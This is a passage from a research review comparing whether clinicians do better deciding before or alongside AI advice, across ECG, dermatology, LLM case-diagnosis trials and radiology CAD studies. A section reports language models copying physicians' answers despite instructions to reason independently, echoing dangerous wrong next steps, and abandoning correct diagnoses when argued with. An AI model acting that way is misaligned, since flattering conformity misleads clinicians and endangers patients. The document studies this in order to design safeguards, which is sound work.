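The results for the ECG novices fit the model's predictions, as do those for the radiologists who read knee scans without heatmaps. The AI was about as accurate as those radiologists working alone, and the order made little difference to them. The results for the ECG experts do not fit, because the AI was barely better than they were, yet the order made a large difference. The skin photograph results do not fit either, because the AI was several times as accurate as the physicians, which should have strongly favoured concurrent reading. However, the concurrent readers gave their final answers after the AI's diagnosis had disappeared,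 and physicians who were mostly guessing had no strong first opinion to defend in either order.

The sequential readers' willingness to revise their answers probably explains more of the variation than the AI's accuracy does. The veterinary radiologists changed their answers in about 5% of disagreements. Cabitza and colleagues report that doctors changed about one decision in 20 on the knee scans and three in 20 on the ECGs after seeing the AI's answer. If the doctors' errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on roughly a third of the knee scans and half of the ECGs, and changed their minds in about 15% of the knee scan disagreements and up to 30% of the ECG ones. Novices made most of the changes on the ECGs.

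All of these experts kept most of their answers, but the veterinary radiologists revised theirs by far the least often. One reason may be the amount of work involved, since they had to compare 33 findings with the AI's on every X-ray and go back to the image to reconsider any of them. A cardiologist checking one diagnosis against one suggestion has much less to do. Sequential readers might therefore revise more answers if the interface showed them only the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, which is one of the designs Fogliato and colleagues suggest testing.

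Whether doctors can give more than one answer seems to matter too. With the AI's help, the primary care physicians ranked the right skin condition first in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%, and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%, up from about 16%. In more than a quarter of cases, then, the right diagnosis was second or third on the list. A doctor who can list several possibilities can add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own. These physicians may have been more willing to add an answer than to drop one, like the veterinary radiologists, who added flagged findings more readily than they withdrew unflagged ones.

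Case difficulty is the hardest factor to compare, because a case can be difficult for people but not for the AI. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to outperform physicians when a skin disease showed only subtle signs, and to do poorly on atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the photograph. On the dog X-rays, the order mattered mainly for findings that radiologists often disagree about. When the AI flagged these findings, concurrent readers reported 73% of them and sequential readers 64%. The two groups barely differed on other findings. The order therefore probably has its largest effect when clinicians are unsure. Whether that effect is good depends on the AI's accuracy on those cases, which may be very different from its average accuracy.

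## Case-diagnosis experiments that compared the two orders

Two experiments compared the two orders on written cases, which physicians diagnose from the history, examination and test results. All of these findings are on the page, whereas an AI mark on a scan can steer where a radiologist looks. One experiment favoured sequential reading. In the other, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored slightly higher than those who decided first, but the AI had often copied the answers of those who decided first.

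### Physicians who thought aloud

In an experiment published in *Management Science* in 2025, Yin and colleagues had physicians think aloud while diagnosing. Some received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, some received it alongside the clinical information, and some received none. Physicians who got the advice after their initial diagnosis were the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence most closely matched how often they were right. Those without advice did worst on both measures. The abstract ranks the three conditions but doesn't report how large the differences were.

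The physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. By contrast, the veterinary radiologists who read dog X-rays kept nearly all their first answers.

In the earlier accuracy model, sequential reading protected correct judgments but left more mistakes uncorrected. Yin and colleagues' result suggests that physicians can avoid this drawback if they study the AI's reasons. If deciding first makes physicians accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice, it is the better order regardless of how accurate the AI is.

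Thinking aloud may have helped the sequential group, though, because a physician who has to talk through a case before seeing any advice can't easily skim it, as a busy physician on a ward might. The sequential group also returned to each case after diagnosing it, and some of their gain may come from that second look, which they could take without AI.

The advice probably did not depend on what the physicians had answered. Two years before ChatGPT was released, Yin, Ngiam and Teo (2020) described, in *Work Design in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Applications*, their plan to test the timing of advice with a new diagnostic algorithm. Such an algorithm normally gives the same output for a case whatever the physician thinks of it, whereas a chatbot's output may change if it has read the physician's answer.

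### A chatbot that compares two opinions

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues suspected that the physicians needed a better way of working with the model. They therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions, without retraining it, to analyse a case independently, compare its reasoning with the physician's and invite discussion.

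The 70 participants were American physicians, 39 of them still in training, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. Each had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had written them.

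In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the chatbot at the start and could use its analysis while forming their own, which is close to concurrent reading. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

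The chatbot also synthesized the two opinions in a table that showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence. AI-second physicians saw this synthesis straight after the AI's recommendations, while AI-first physicians could ask for it after reading the AI's analysis.

| | Conventional resources | AI second | AI first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
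| Answers graded | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Mean score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Mean time per case | | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | |

Both AI groups scored significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that deciding before consulting the AI has a large overall benefit, at least with this chatbot.

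The paper reports a mean score of 87% for the AI alone and a median of 89.5%. The abstract rounds the median to 90% and lists it alongside the physicians' mean scores, which makes the AI appear five points ahead of the AI-first physicians. The difference between the means was two points. The 87% is itself approximate, because the AI proposed seven next steps without ranking them and Everett and colleagues graded only the first three.

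### Final diagnoses and next steps

The orders differed more on the decisions that would affect a patient. On the final diagnosis and next steps, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). On the rest of the answer, the difference was only 0.4 points. The final diagnosis and next steps account for four of the 19 points, so the AI-first advantage there was about a third of a point per case and had little effect on the total score.

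The evidence for this difference is weaker than its p-value of 0.026 suggests. Everett and colleagues analyzed the total score with a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between physicians, but they analyzed final diagnoses and next steps with a simple t-test on individual cases. Each physician completed about four cases, and four answers from one physician provide less information than one answer from each of four physicians, so the t-test probably understates the uncertainty.

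Physicians who saw the AI's advice after making their own assessment used it. Their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and the number of perfect scores on this part rose from 61 to 88. Most gains were one or two points, but in eight cases the score went from zero to four. All but one of the losses were a single point. These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because they had a written critique of their reasoning.

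A third of AI-second physicians typed nothing to the chatbot beyond the required case and answers, compared with 11% of AI-first physicians. The AI-second physicians who did chat treated it as a colleague more often than AI-first physicians did, praising its ideas and thanking it.

### Limits of the trial

The 75% for conventional resources is the average score of the AI-second group's first answers. The AI-first physicians never answered without AI, so we don't know whether the two groups were equally accurate to begin with. The ECG experiment had the same weakness. The two groups had almost identical shares of trainees, but over half of the AI-first group worked at one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the AI-second group.

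Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions, not individual physicians. Up to five physicians joined each online session. They all used the same order, and the same researcher demonstrated the system and answered questions. A problem in one session, such as a confusing demonstration, could therefore affect several physicians in the same group. The analysis allowed for differences between physicians and between cases but not between sessions, so the confidence interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

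The researchers planned for enough cases to detect a ten-point difference between the orders, which is larger than the benefit of AI in either group. Their calculation treated the cases as independent, so it overstated the trial's power. A three-point difference could matter to a hospital that diagnoses thousands of patients, and this trial could easily have missed it.

Six physicians, all in the AI-second group, did not follow the instructions. Everett and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, which is the usual way to preserve the benefits of randomisation. Without them, AI-second physicians took an average of 723 seconds per case, and the time saved by AI-first grew from a non-significant 57 seconds to a significant 92. The 92-second difference is probably closer to the extra time sequential reading takes when physicians follow the instructions, although removing people from only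 one group can bias the comparison.

The chatbot also broke its instructions by leaving out the synthesis in 10% of AI-second cases. It told one AI-first physician that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) had a fever, then withdrew the claim when the physician objected.

### When the AI anchors on the physician

The most consequential failure, and one harder for physicians to notice, was that the chatbot did not analyze the case independently of the AI-second physicians' answers. Its instructions told it to complete its own analysis before considering those answers. But the physicians had pasted them in with the case, and a language model generates its response from all the text in the conversation, including text it is told to set aside.

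Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI had copied physicians' answers in a random sample of 58 encounters, half from the AI-first group and half from the AI-second group. In the AI-second half, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. Because a good physician and a good AI will often list the same diseases, the researchers also estimated how much overlap would occur without copying. They compared AI-second physicians' answers with AI lists for the same cases from the AI-first group, where the model had not been given a physician's answer. All three diagnoses matched only 3% of the time. For next steps, overlap was complete 52% of the time when the AI had been given the physician's answers and 24% when it had not.

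The sample covered only two of the six cases, but a larger test had the same result. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) replayed physicians' answers from the trial to GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4, 20 times each. The model listed at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when given only the case, and in 79.4% when also given the physician's answers.

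An AI's agreement with a physician is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right if the AI sometimes copies the physician. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 60% of the time, and an independent AI lists the same diagnosis in 90% of cases where the physician is right and 20% where the physician is wrong. When the AI lists it, the chance that the physician is right rises from 60% to 87%. If the AI instead copies the physician's diagnosis half the time and produces its list independently the other half, it will list the diagnosis in 95% of cases where the physician is right and 60% where the physician is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance that the physician is right to only 70%.

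The physician sees the same agreement whether the AI reached a diagnosis independently or copied it from the physician. In the trial's survey, 97% of AI-second physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas. The synthesis made this worse, because its table could list a diagnosis the AI had copied as one that both the physician and the AI had proposed.

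Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when the physician is wrong. They gave 21 configurations of eight language models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a physician's list from which they had removed the true diagnosis. On average, the models listed the true diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they saw only the case. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points. GPT-5 dropped by 10.4 points with extended reasoning off but by less than five at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

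The misleading answers also included next steps that an inexperienced physician might plausibly suggest. Experts judged that some of these could cause a patient's death. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps as its own advice at least once, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both on their highest reasoning settings.

When physicians shared a list that included the true diagnosis, every model listed that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points on average. Some of that increase may come from better reasoning and some is certainly copying, but the experiment cannot separate the two. Either way, the physician gains little when the AI returns a correct diagnosis that the physician supplied.

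### Keeping the second opinion independent

The surest way to stop a model from copying a physician's answer is to withhold the answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily. The name is confusing because it describes only what the model sees, and the physician can still decide first.

In practice, the physician would record a provisional diagnosis in a form the model cannot read. The software would send the model only the case, in a new conversation, and save its answer. It could do this before the physician opens the case, so nobody would have to wait. The saved answer would appear once the physician had committed to a diagnosis. A separate request could then give the model both answers and ask it to synthesize them.

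This design keeps any good idea the physician had, because the physician's recorded answer goes into the synthesis. It also makes disagreement between the physician and the chatbot meaningful. In one of the protocol breaches in Everett and colleagues' study, a few physicians accidentally did something similar by pasting in only the case, which left the chatbot with no physician's answer to copy.

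The physician would still need to check the synthesis, because the model sees the physician's opinion at that point and can shift towards it. The model's original list should therefore stay on the screen unchanged for comparison. The model can also shift in conversation afterwards. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. It also switched 100% of the time when it was wrong and they argued for the right diagnosis, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the physician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but it accepted only about a quarter of valid corrections.

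When a system must be given the physician's answer, an easier remedy is to add a statement that the physician is not confident in it. This restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading answers and preserved the benefit of good ones. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps, so withholding the answer is a better safeguard.

Withholding the physician's answer from the AI cannot remove all of the physician's influence, because physicians usually write the case descriptions too. A physician who suspects a lung infection will ask about coughing and travel, and may never ask the question that points to a clot. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), the AI worked only from the conversation between the physician and a simulated patient.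 When its leading suggestions were wrong, physicians who could not see them still gave a matching wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for physicians who could see them, a difference that could be due to chance. Difficult cases explain some of the overlap among physicians who saw no suggestions, but some may also arise because the AI had only the answers to questions the physician asked.

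### Why the two experiments disagree

Yin and colleagues found that deciding before seeing the AI's output was better. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference between the two orders, with a hint that seeing the AI's output first was better. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Everett and colleagues' confidence interval includes a small advantage for deciding first, and the advantage that Yin and colleagues found may also have been small.

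If the difference is real, the AI's copying of physicians' answers is a likely cause. In Everett and colleagues' trial, AI-second physicians received advice that leaned towards the answers they had already given, while AI-first physicians received the AI's independent opinion. The trial therefore varied the quality of the advice as well as the order, and the AI-second group got the worse advice. If the chatbot had given that group an independent opinion too, the group might have matched or outperformed the AI-first group. Yin and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, probably gave both groups the same advice.

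The amount of wrong advice may also matter. Yin and colleagues credit sequential reading with helping physicians tell right advice from wrong, which is useful only if some of the advice is wrong. Everett and colleagues' AI averaged 87% on cases where physicians averaged 75%, so following its advice was usually a good choice. The earlier accuracy model predicts that concurrent reading works better when the AI is this much more accurate than its users.

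Everett and colleagues encouraged critical thinking by telling physicians in both groups that the chatbot could be wrong and should be challenged. AI-first physicians could also ask for a critique that compared the chatbot's reasoning with theirs. Yin and colleagues found that physicians who saw advice early engaged less with the reasons given for it. A chatbot that invites discussion may have partly offset this lower engagement in the Everett experiment, making the order matter less.

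A trial like Everett and colleagues' could separate these explanations if it included a third group in which physicians decide first and the model never sees their answers. If that group beat the ordinary AI-second group, copying would be part of the explanation. If it also beat the AI-first group, the results would agree with Yin and colleagues'.

### Newer language models

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used both orders with a newer reasoning model. The researchers built PULSE, which proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature for evidence on them and revises its list. They tested it on 82 difficult hormone-related cases, most of them rare diseases. PULSE put the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents working alone.

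Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers with PULSE, reaching accuracies of 48% to 56%. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output with the case and reached 45% to 62%. The residents did at least as well as the specialists, although residents working alone were much weaker. The similar ranges don't show that the two orders are equally good, because few people used each order and only one order included residents.

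The two groups differed more in how often they agreed with PULSE. Among physicians who decided first, either the physician or PULSE, but not both, had the right leading diagnosis in 6% to 15% of cases. Among concurrent users, this happened in 12% to 37% of cases. As in the re-arrest experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's output ended up closer to it. Huang and colleagues conclude that concurrent users treated PULSE as an additional source of ideas and kept their independent judgment.

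The residents may instead have relied on PULSE's lower-ranked diagnoses. PULSE gave four diagnoses per case, and in 22% of cases the right one was listed but not ranked first. A resident who chose the second diagnosis would count as disagreeing with PULSE despite relying on it entirely. That would help explain how residents who were right in 23% of cases when working alone could sometimes be right when PULSE's first diagnosis was wrong.

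A larger trial would need to randomly assign physicians to an order and include enough wrong advice to measure overreliance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* comes close. In that trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. But physicians consulted the recommendations whenever they liked, and the trial tested a behavioural nudge instead of the order.

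Other recent experiments used only the sequential order, and their results differ on how well it keeps clinicians from abandoning correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They adopted the model's answer in 64% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but despite having decided first, they gave up their own answer in 35% of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

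Physicians kept their correct answer only 35% of the time when wrong advice came with a citation they judged to support it, compared with 92% when it did not. The citation may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found the advice convincing may also have judged its citation more generously.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, found much less harm. Of 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, 53 diagnosed difficult kidney cases and then saw suggestions from GPT-5, while 44 worked without AI. Participants corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The rate of harm from wrong advice was probably higher than this, because GPT-5 was wrong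 on less than a quarter of cases, so many of the 69 answers must have been on cases where it was right.

The trial also suggests that people may be less careful with a first answer when they know that AI advice is coming. Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, participants in the AI group included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for participants who worked without AI. The two groups had similar backgrounds and took about the same time overall, although the AI group also had to read the suggestions and reconsider. The AI group may therefore have hurried through the first answer.

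This can also lead researchers to overstate the benefit of AI. The AI group reached 57.5%, 32 points above its own first answers but only 20 points above the group without AI. Everett and colleagues measured the benefit against first answers, so they could have overstated it in the same way. However, their physicians showed no sign of hurrying. Their first answers scored 75%, close to the 74% median of physicians who used conventional resources on the same cases in the 2024 trial. They were paid for the hour, supervised by a researcher and told to put quality before quantity, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues' participants were unpaid volunteers.

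## Computer-aided detection studies of sensitivity and reading time

Most evidence on how long sequential and concurrent review take comes from radiology, where researchers have compared the two ways of using computer-aided detection (CAD) since at least 2007. The researchers measure how many nodules or polyps radiologists find, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take.

### What a reader study counts

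The usual experiment is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists read the same stored scans with and without the software. Researchers compare the readings with a reference standard, usually the consensus of senior radiologists who took no part in the test. Because the same people read the same scans each time, a hard case or a weak reader affects both sets of results.

In *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* (2021), Hsu, Ko and colleagues gave six readers 150 CT scans containing 340 small nodules. Without CAD, the readers made 1,306 of 2,040 possible detections, a sensitivity of 64%. These results are correlated, since all six readers may miss the same faint nodule and one tired reader may miss dozens. Singh and colleagues warn that confidence intervals that ignore this correlation are too narrow. None of the seven studies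 they reviewed published the detail needed to correct for it.

Sensitivity also depends on whether it is measured per lesion or per patient. In a study of colon scans, experienced radiologists reading without CAD found only 30% of the polyps but identified 57.5% of the patients who had any, because finding one polyp is enough to send a patient for a colonoscopy.

The reference standard can exaggerate the benefit of CAD. In one study that Ewals and colleagues reviewed, the reference list contained everything that either the radiologists or the software had found, and sensitivity rose from 34.2% to 88.4% with CAD. Such a list omits nodules that both missed and counts those that only the software found as misses by the radiologist. The exaggeration is probably about the same for sequential and concurrent reading.

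Readers can do the unaided and aided readings in one sitting, as with Tomiyama and colleagues' chest X-rays, or weeks apart, as with the mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024). A concurrent reading has to take place in a separate session, because a reader who has just read a case cannot read it again as if it were new.

### Lung nodules

Six of the papers in the review by Ewals and colleagues reported reading times. Compared with unaided reading, concurrent reading took 11.3% to 30% less time and sequential reading took 11% to 26% more. These ranges exclude one study that gave only approximate times, in which reading time fell from about 15 minutes to between five and ten with concurrent reading.

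Only two of the papers tested both orders with the same software. One was Hsu and colleagues' experiment. In the other, *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a deep-learning system on 40 low-dose scans of patients with cancer elsewhere in the body. Their eight readers ranged from interns to experienced chest radiologists.

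| | Unaided | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues: nodules found | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Specificity | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Time per scan | 156 seconds | 124 seconds | 197 seconds |
| Hu and colleagues: nodules found | 44% | 65% | 67% |
| False positives per scan | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Time per scan | 235 seconds | 165 seconds | 294 seconds |

In both experiments, CAD helped radiologists find many more nodules, and the reading order hardly affected how many they found. Sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with sequential reading in each experiment, but neither difference was statistically significant. The difference in Hu and colleagues' experiment came close, with a p-value of 0.033 against a threshold of 0.017, adjusted for three comparisons.

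Two experiments gave the same small advantage, which is mild evidence that it is real. But Hu and colleagues always held the sequential session last, when their readers had already seen every scan twice in the previous 14 weeks. Memory or practice could easily account for the two-point difference. The effect also varied widely between readers. One resident found 67% of the nodules in sequential reading and 58% in concurrent reading, while another found 62% and 67%.

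If the two points are real, they take a lot of extra reading time. Hsu and colleagues' sequential readers found 41 more nodules than the concurrent readers over 900 readings, but each reading took 73 seconds longer, which works out to about 27 extra minutes per extra nodule. The same calculation for Hu and colleagues' readers gives 12 minutes. Most of these nodules would also prove harmless. In the full group of 117 patients from whom Hu and colleagues drew their 40 scans, only 27 of about 650 nodules grew within a year.

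The software in Hsu and colleagues' experiment found 86% of the nodules on its own, more than the radiologists found with its help. The radiologists must therefore have dismissed or overlooked correct marks on at least 6% of the nodules in concurrent reading and at least 4% in sequential reading. Showing the marks from the start did not reduce this underreliance.

Older comparisons disagree about whether concurrent CAD improves sensitivity. Beyer and colleagues found in 2007 that concurrent readers were faster than unaided readers but found no more nodules, and sometimes fewer. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, suggest that these readers missed nodules because they spent less time searching, which offset the additional nodules they found with the CAD marks. Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided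 detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, had six radiologists read 50 scans both concurrently and sequentially, and concurrent reading was faster and also improved sensitivity. A 2023 review by Gleeson and colleagues described the performance of concurrent readers as "minimally poorer" than that of sequential readers.

Newer reviews contain few direct comparisons of the two reading orders. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a 2024 review of lung cancer screening, covers eight studies of AI-assisted reading. Seven used only concurrent reading, and one used both orders. In two of the concurrent studies, AI raised trained radiologists' sensitivity by 5 to 13 percentage points for nodules large enough to need action, but lowered their specificity by 3 to 6 points. Sequential readers in Hu and colleagues' experiment showed the same trade-off between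 higher sensitivity and more false alarms.

Singh and colleagues pooled the reading times in 2026 and found no significant effect for either sequential or concurrent reading. Sequential reading added an average of 77.5 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.5 seconds saved to 212.6 seconds added. Concurrent reading saved an average of 11.4 seconds, but its interval ran from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes added, which is too wide to tell us much about its effect. The concurrent estimate pooled only two studies. Hu and colleagues' experiment was not among the seven studies that Singh and colleagues included.

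### What the percentages mean for a day's work

Suppose a radiologist reads 40 scans a day at ten minutes each, for a total of 400 minutes. If the percentages from Ewals and colleagues' review apply, the same scans would take 280 to 355 minutes with concurrent reading and 444 to 504 minutes with sequential reading. In the original 400 minutes, the radiologist could finish at least 45 scans with concurrent reading but at most 36 with sequential reading.

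These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The readers in the two direct comparisons spent only two and a half to four minutes on a scan without CAD, because they were looking only for nodules. In a ten-minute reading, the reader also checks the heart, lymph nodes and bones and writes the report, and nodule software speeds up none of these tasks.

It may be safer to compare reading times in seconds than in percentages. Hsu and colleagues' readers saved 32 seconds per scan with concurrent reading and spent 41 more with sequential reading. Over a day of 40 scans, that is 21 minutes saved or 27 minutes added. For Hu and colleagues' readers, it is 47 minutes saved or 39 added. Sequential reading would therefore take about 50 to 85 minutes a day longer than concurrent reading, whereas applying the two experiments' percentages to the full ten minutes per scan gives a difference of more than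 three hours. The three-hour estimate would be closer for a radiologist who takes ten minutes because the lungs contain many nodules. In one study that Singh and colleagues reviewed, patients had 9.5 nodules on average, and an unaided reading took 582 seconds.

The effect of AI on reading time also depends on the mix of patients. Gleeson and colleagues report that AI shortened the reading of normal screening mammograms and slightly lengthened the reading of abnormal ones. Nearly two thirds of the scans in Hsu and colleagues' test contained nodules. If the same pattern holds for lung CT, concurrent reading would save more time in a clinic where most scans are clear than in their test.

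Whether sequential reading takes longer is also less certain outside nodule detection. Neither the veterinary radiologists nor the physicians using GPT-4 took significantly longer when they decided before seeing the AI output.

### Polyps in the colon

In CT colonography, radiologists search CT scans of the colon for polyps, growths on the bowel wall that can turn into cancer. The colon is long and folded, so the search is slow and even experienced radiologists miss many polyps. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, Steve Halligan's group in London compared sequential and concurrent use of CAD with unaided reading. The study used 16 experienced radiologists and 102 patients, 56 of whom had polyps. Medicsight, which made the software, ran the trials that supplied the data.

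| Experienced radiologists | Unaided | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with any polyp correctly identified | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Patients without polyps correctly cleared | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Patients with a polyp of 6 mm or more identified | 65.9% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Individual polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 54.0% | 60.1% |

Sequential reading was ahead by 2.3 points in sensitivity and 0.7 in specificity. To combine the two, Halligan's group calculated a net benefit:

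net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/*W*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Here *p* is the share of the screened population with polyps, taken as 25%, and *W* is the number of false positives people would accept for one more true positive, which patients and health professionals had put at six in an earlier survey. With these values, a point of specificity counts half as much as a point of sensitivity. Sequential reading scores 6.9 − 2.0 × 0.5, or about 6 points, and concurrent reading scores 4.6 − 2.7 × 0.5, or about 3.

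Only sequential reading produced a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, and the group concluded that it is the more accurate order. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the 95% confidence intervals for the gain overlap so much that the two orders could be equally good. The interval was 2.8 to 11.2 percentage points for sequential reading and −0.2 to 9.3 for concurrent reading. Another group, led by Mang, tested seven moderately experienced radiologists and found that both orders improved their performance, especially concurrent reading.

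With concurrent CAD, the experienced radiologists' average reading time rose from 7.9 to 8.7 minutes per patient. In a separate group of ten radiologists who had never read CT colonography before, reading time fell from 11.2 to 8.9 minutes. CAD also helped these novices more, raising their sensitivity from 39.1% to 53.2%, although their specificity fell from 94.1% to 88.0%.

Halligan's group suspects that the novices looked less carefully at unmarked parts of the colon, while the experienced radiologists were warier of the software. If so, concurrent reading saves time partly because readers search less, which is what advocates of sequential reading fear. The novices still identified far more patients with concurrent CAD than alone, so the benefit of the marks outweighed any loss from the shorter search. The novices were not tested with sequential CAD, so the group's estimate that it would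 have raised their sensitivity by 16.6 points is a guess. It adds the experienced readers' advantage from sequential reading to the novices' gain from concurrent reading.

### Going through the marks first

A third way of using CAD saves time by reversing the sequential order. The radiologist starts with the software's list of suspected polyps, accepts or rejects each one, and then looks quickly through the rest of the colon. Regge, Iussich and colleagues chose this method for an Italian screening trial that planned to invite 20,000 people (*Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, 2014). They wanted to avoid the extra minutes of sequential reading, but they didn't trust the marks alone because polyp software often fails to mark large masses and oddly shaped growths. A quick look is enough to catch most of those, but is much less likely to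 catch a small polyp that the software missed.

An earlier comparison by the same researchers found this method as effective as sequential reading and faster, according to Halligan's group. Regge and colleagues' trial lists im3D, the maker of the software, among its affiliations. The time saved in practice could be substantial, since *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that an experienced radiologist takes an average of 30 minutes to read a screening colonography. That is nearly four times as long as Halligan's experienced readers took, which is another reason to be careful about applying times from a reader study to a clinic.

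Nair and colleagues tested nearly the same procedure for lung nodules, with people instead of software. In a British lung cancer screening trial, specially trained radiographers (the staff who normally operate the scanners) marked the nodules on each scan. A radiologist then reviewed the marks and searched for nodules the radiographer had missed. Four radiologists worked this way for two months and read alone for another two, covering 369 scans in total.

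| Radiologist | Nodules found, alone → with marks | False positives per scan | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% → 90% | 0.31 → 0.37 | 12.4 → 8.6 |
| B | 80% → 98% | 0.47 → 1.38 | 8.8 → 6.2 |
| C | 62% → 85% | 0.06 → 0.21 | 7.0 → 6.9 |
| D | 89% → 90% | 0.48 → 0.42 | 8.3 → 7.0 |
| Average | 77.5% → 90.8% | 0.33 → 0.60 | 9.1 → 7.2 |

Radiologist C, who missed the most nodules alone, gained the most from the marks but saved almost no time. Radiologist D already found nearly nine in ten, so had little to gain. Radiologist B found almost all the nodules with the radiographer's help, but also had nearly three times as many false positives.

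The radiologists read real screening scans as part of their ordinary work, so the times are more realistic than those from a laboratory. But the comparison is less controlled, because each radiologist read different patients in the two periods, although the number of nodules per scan was similar. The radiologists timed themselves to the nearest minute and left some scans untimed. The reference list came from the readers' own findings, including nodules that only a radiographer had spotted and a radiologist then accepted, so it favours reading with marks.

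The 7.2 minutes cover only the radiologist's time. The radiographer had already read the whole scan, so the hospital used a radiographer's time to save a radiologist's, which is scarcer. Nair and colleagues calculate that a national British programme would have to read about 187,500 scans a year. An average saving of 1.9 minutes per scan would free nearly 6,000 hours of radiologists' time a year.

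The results don't apply directly to software. Nair and colleagues cite CAD systems that produced around four false marks per scan when they included nodules as small as 3 mm, and a radiologist must dismiss each one, whereas the radiologists in the British trial rejected at most a fifth of any radiographer's marks. The trial also had no sequential arm. It shows that experienced radiologists who start from good marks can find more nodules in less time, so starting from the marks need not undermine the search that follows.

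### Reading twice in one sitting

The order of reading can also distort measurements of what an AI adds. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, using 500 ultrasound cases of breast lesions. The lesions were already outlined, so the three radiologists only had to judge how likely each one was to be cancer.

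The radiologists first rated each lesion without the AI, then saw its assessment and immediately rated the lesion again. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the lesions with the AI's assessment on the screen from the start. Barinov and colleagues call this an "independent" read, but it is concurrent reading. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

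| | Alone | Sequential | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.817 |

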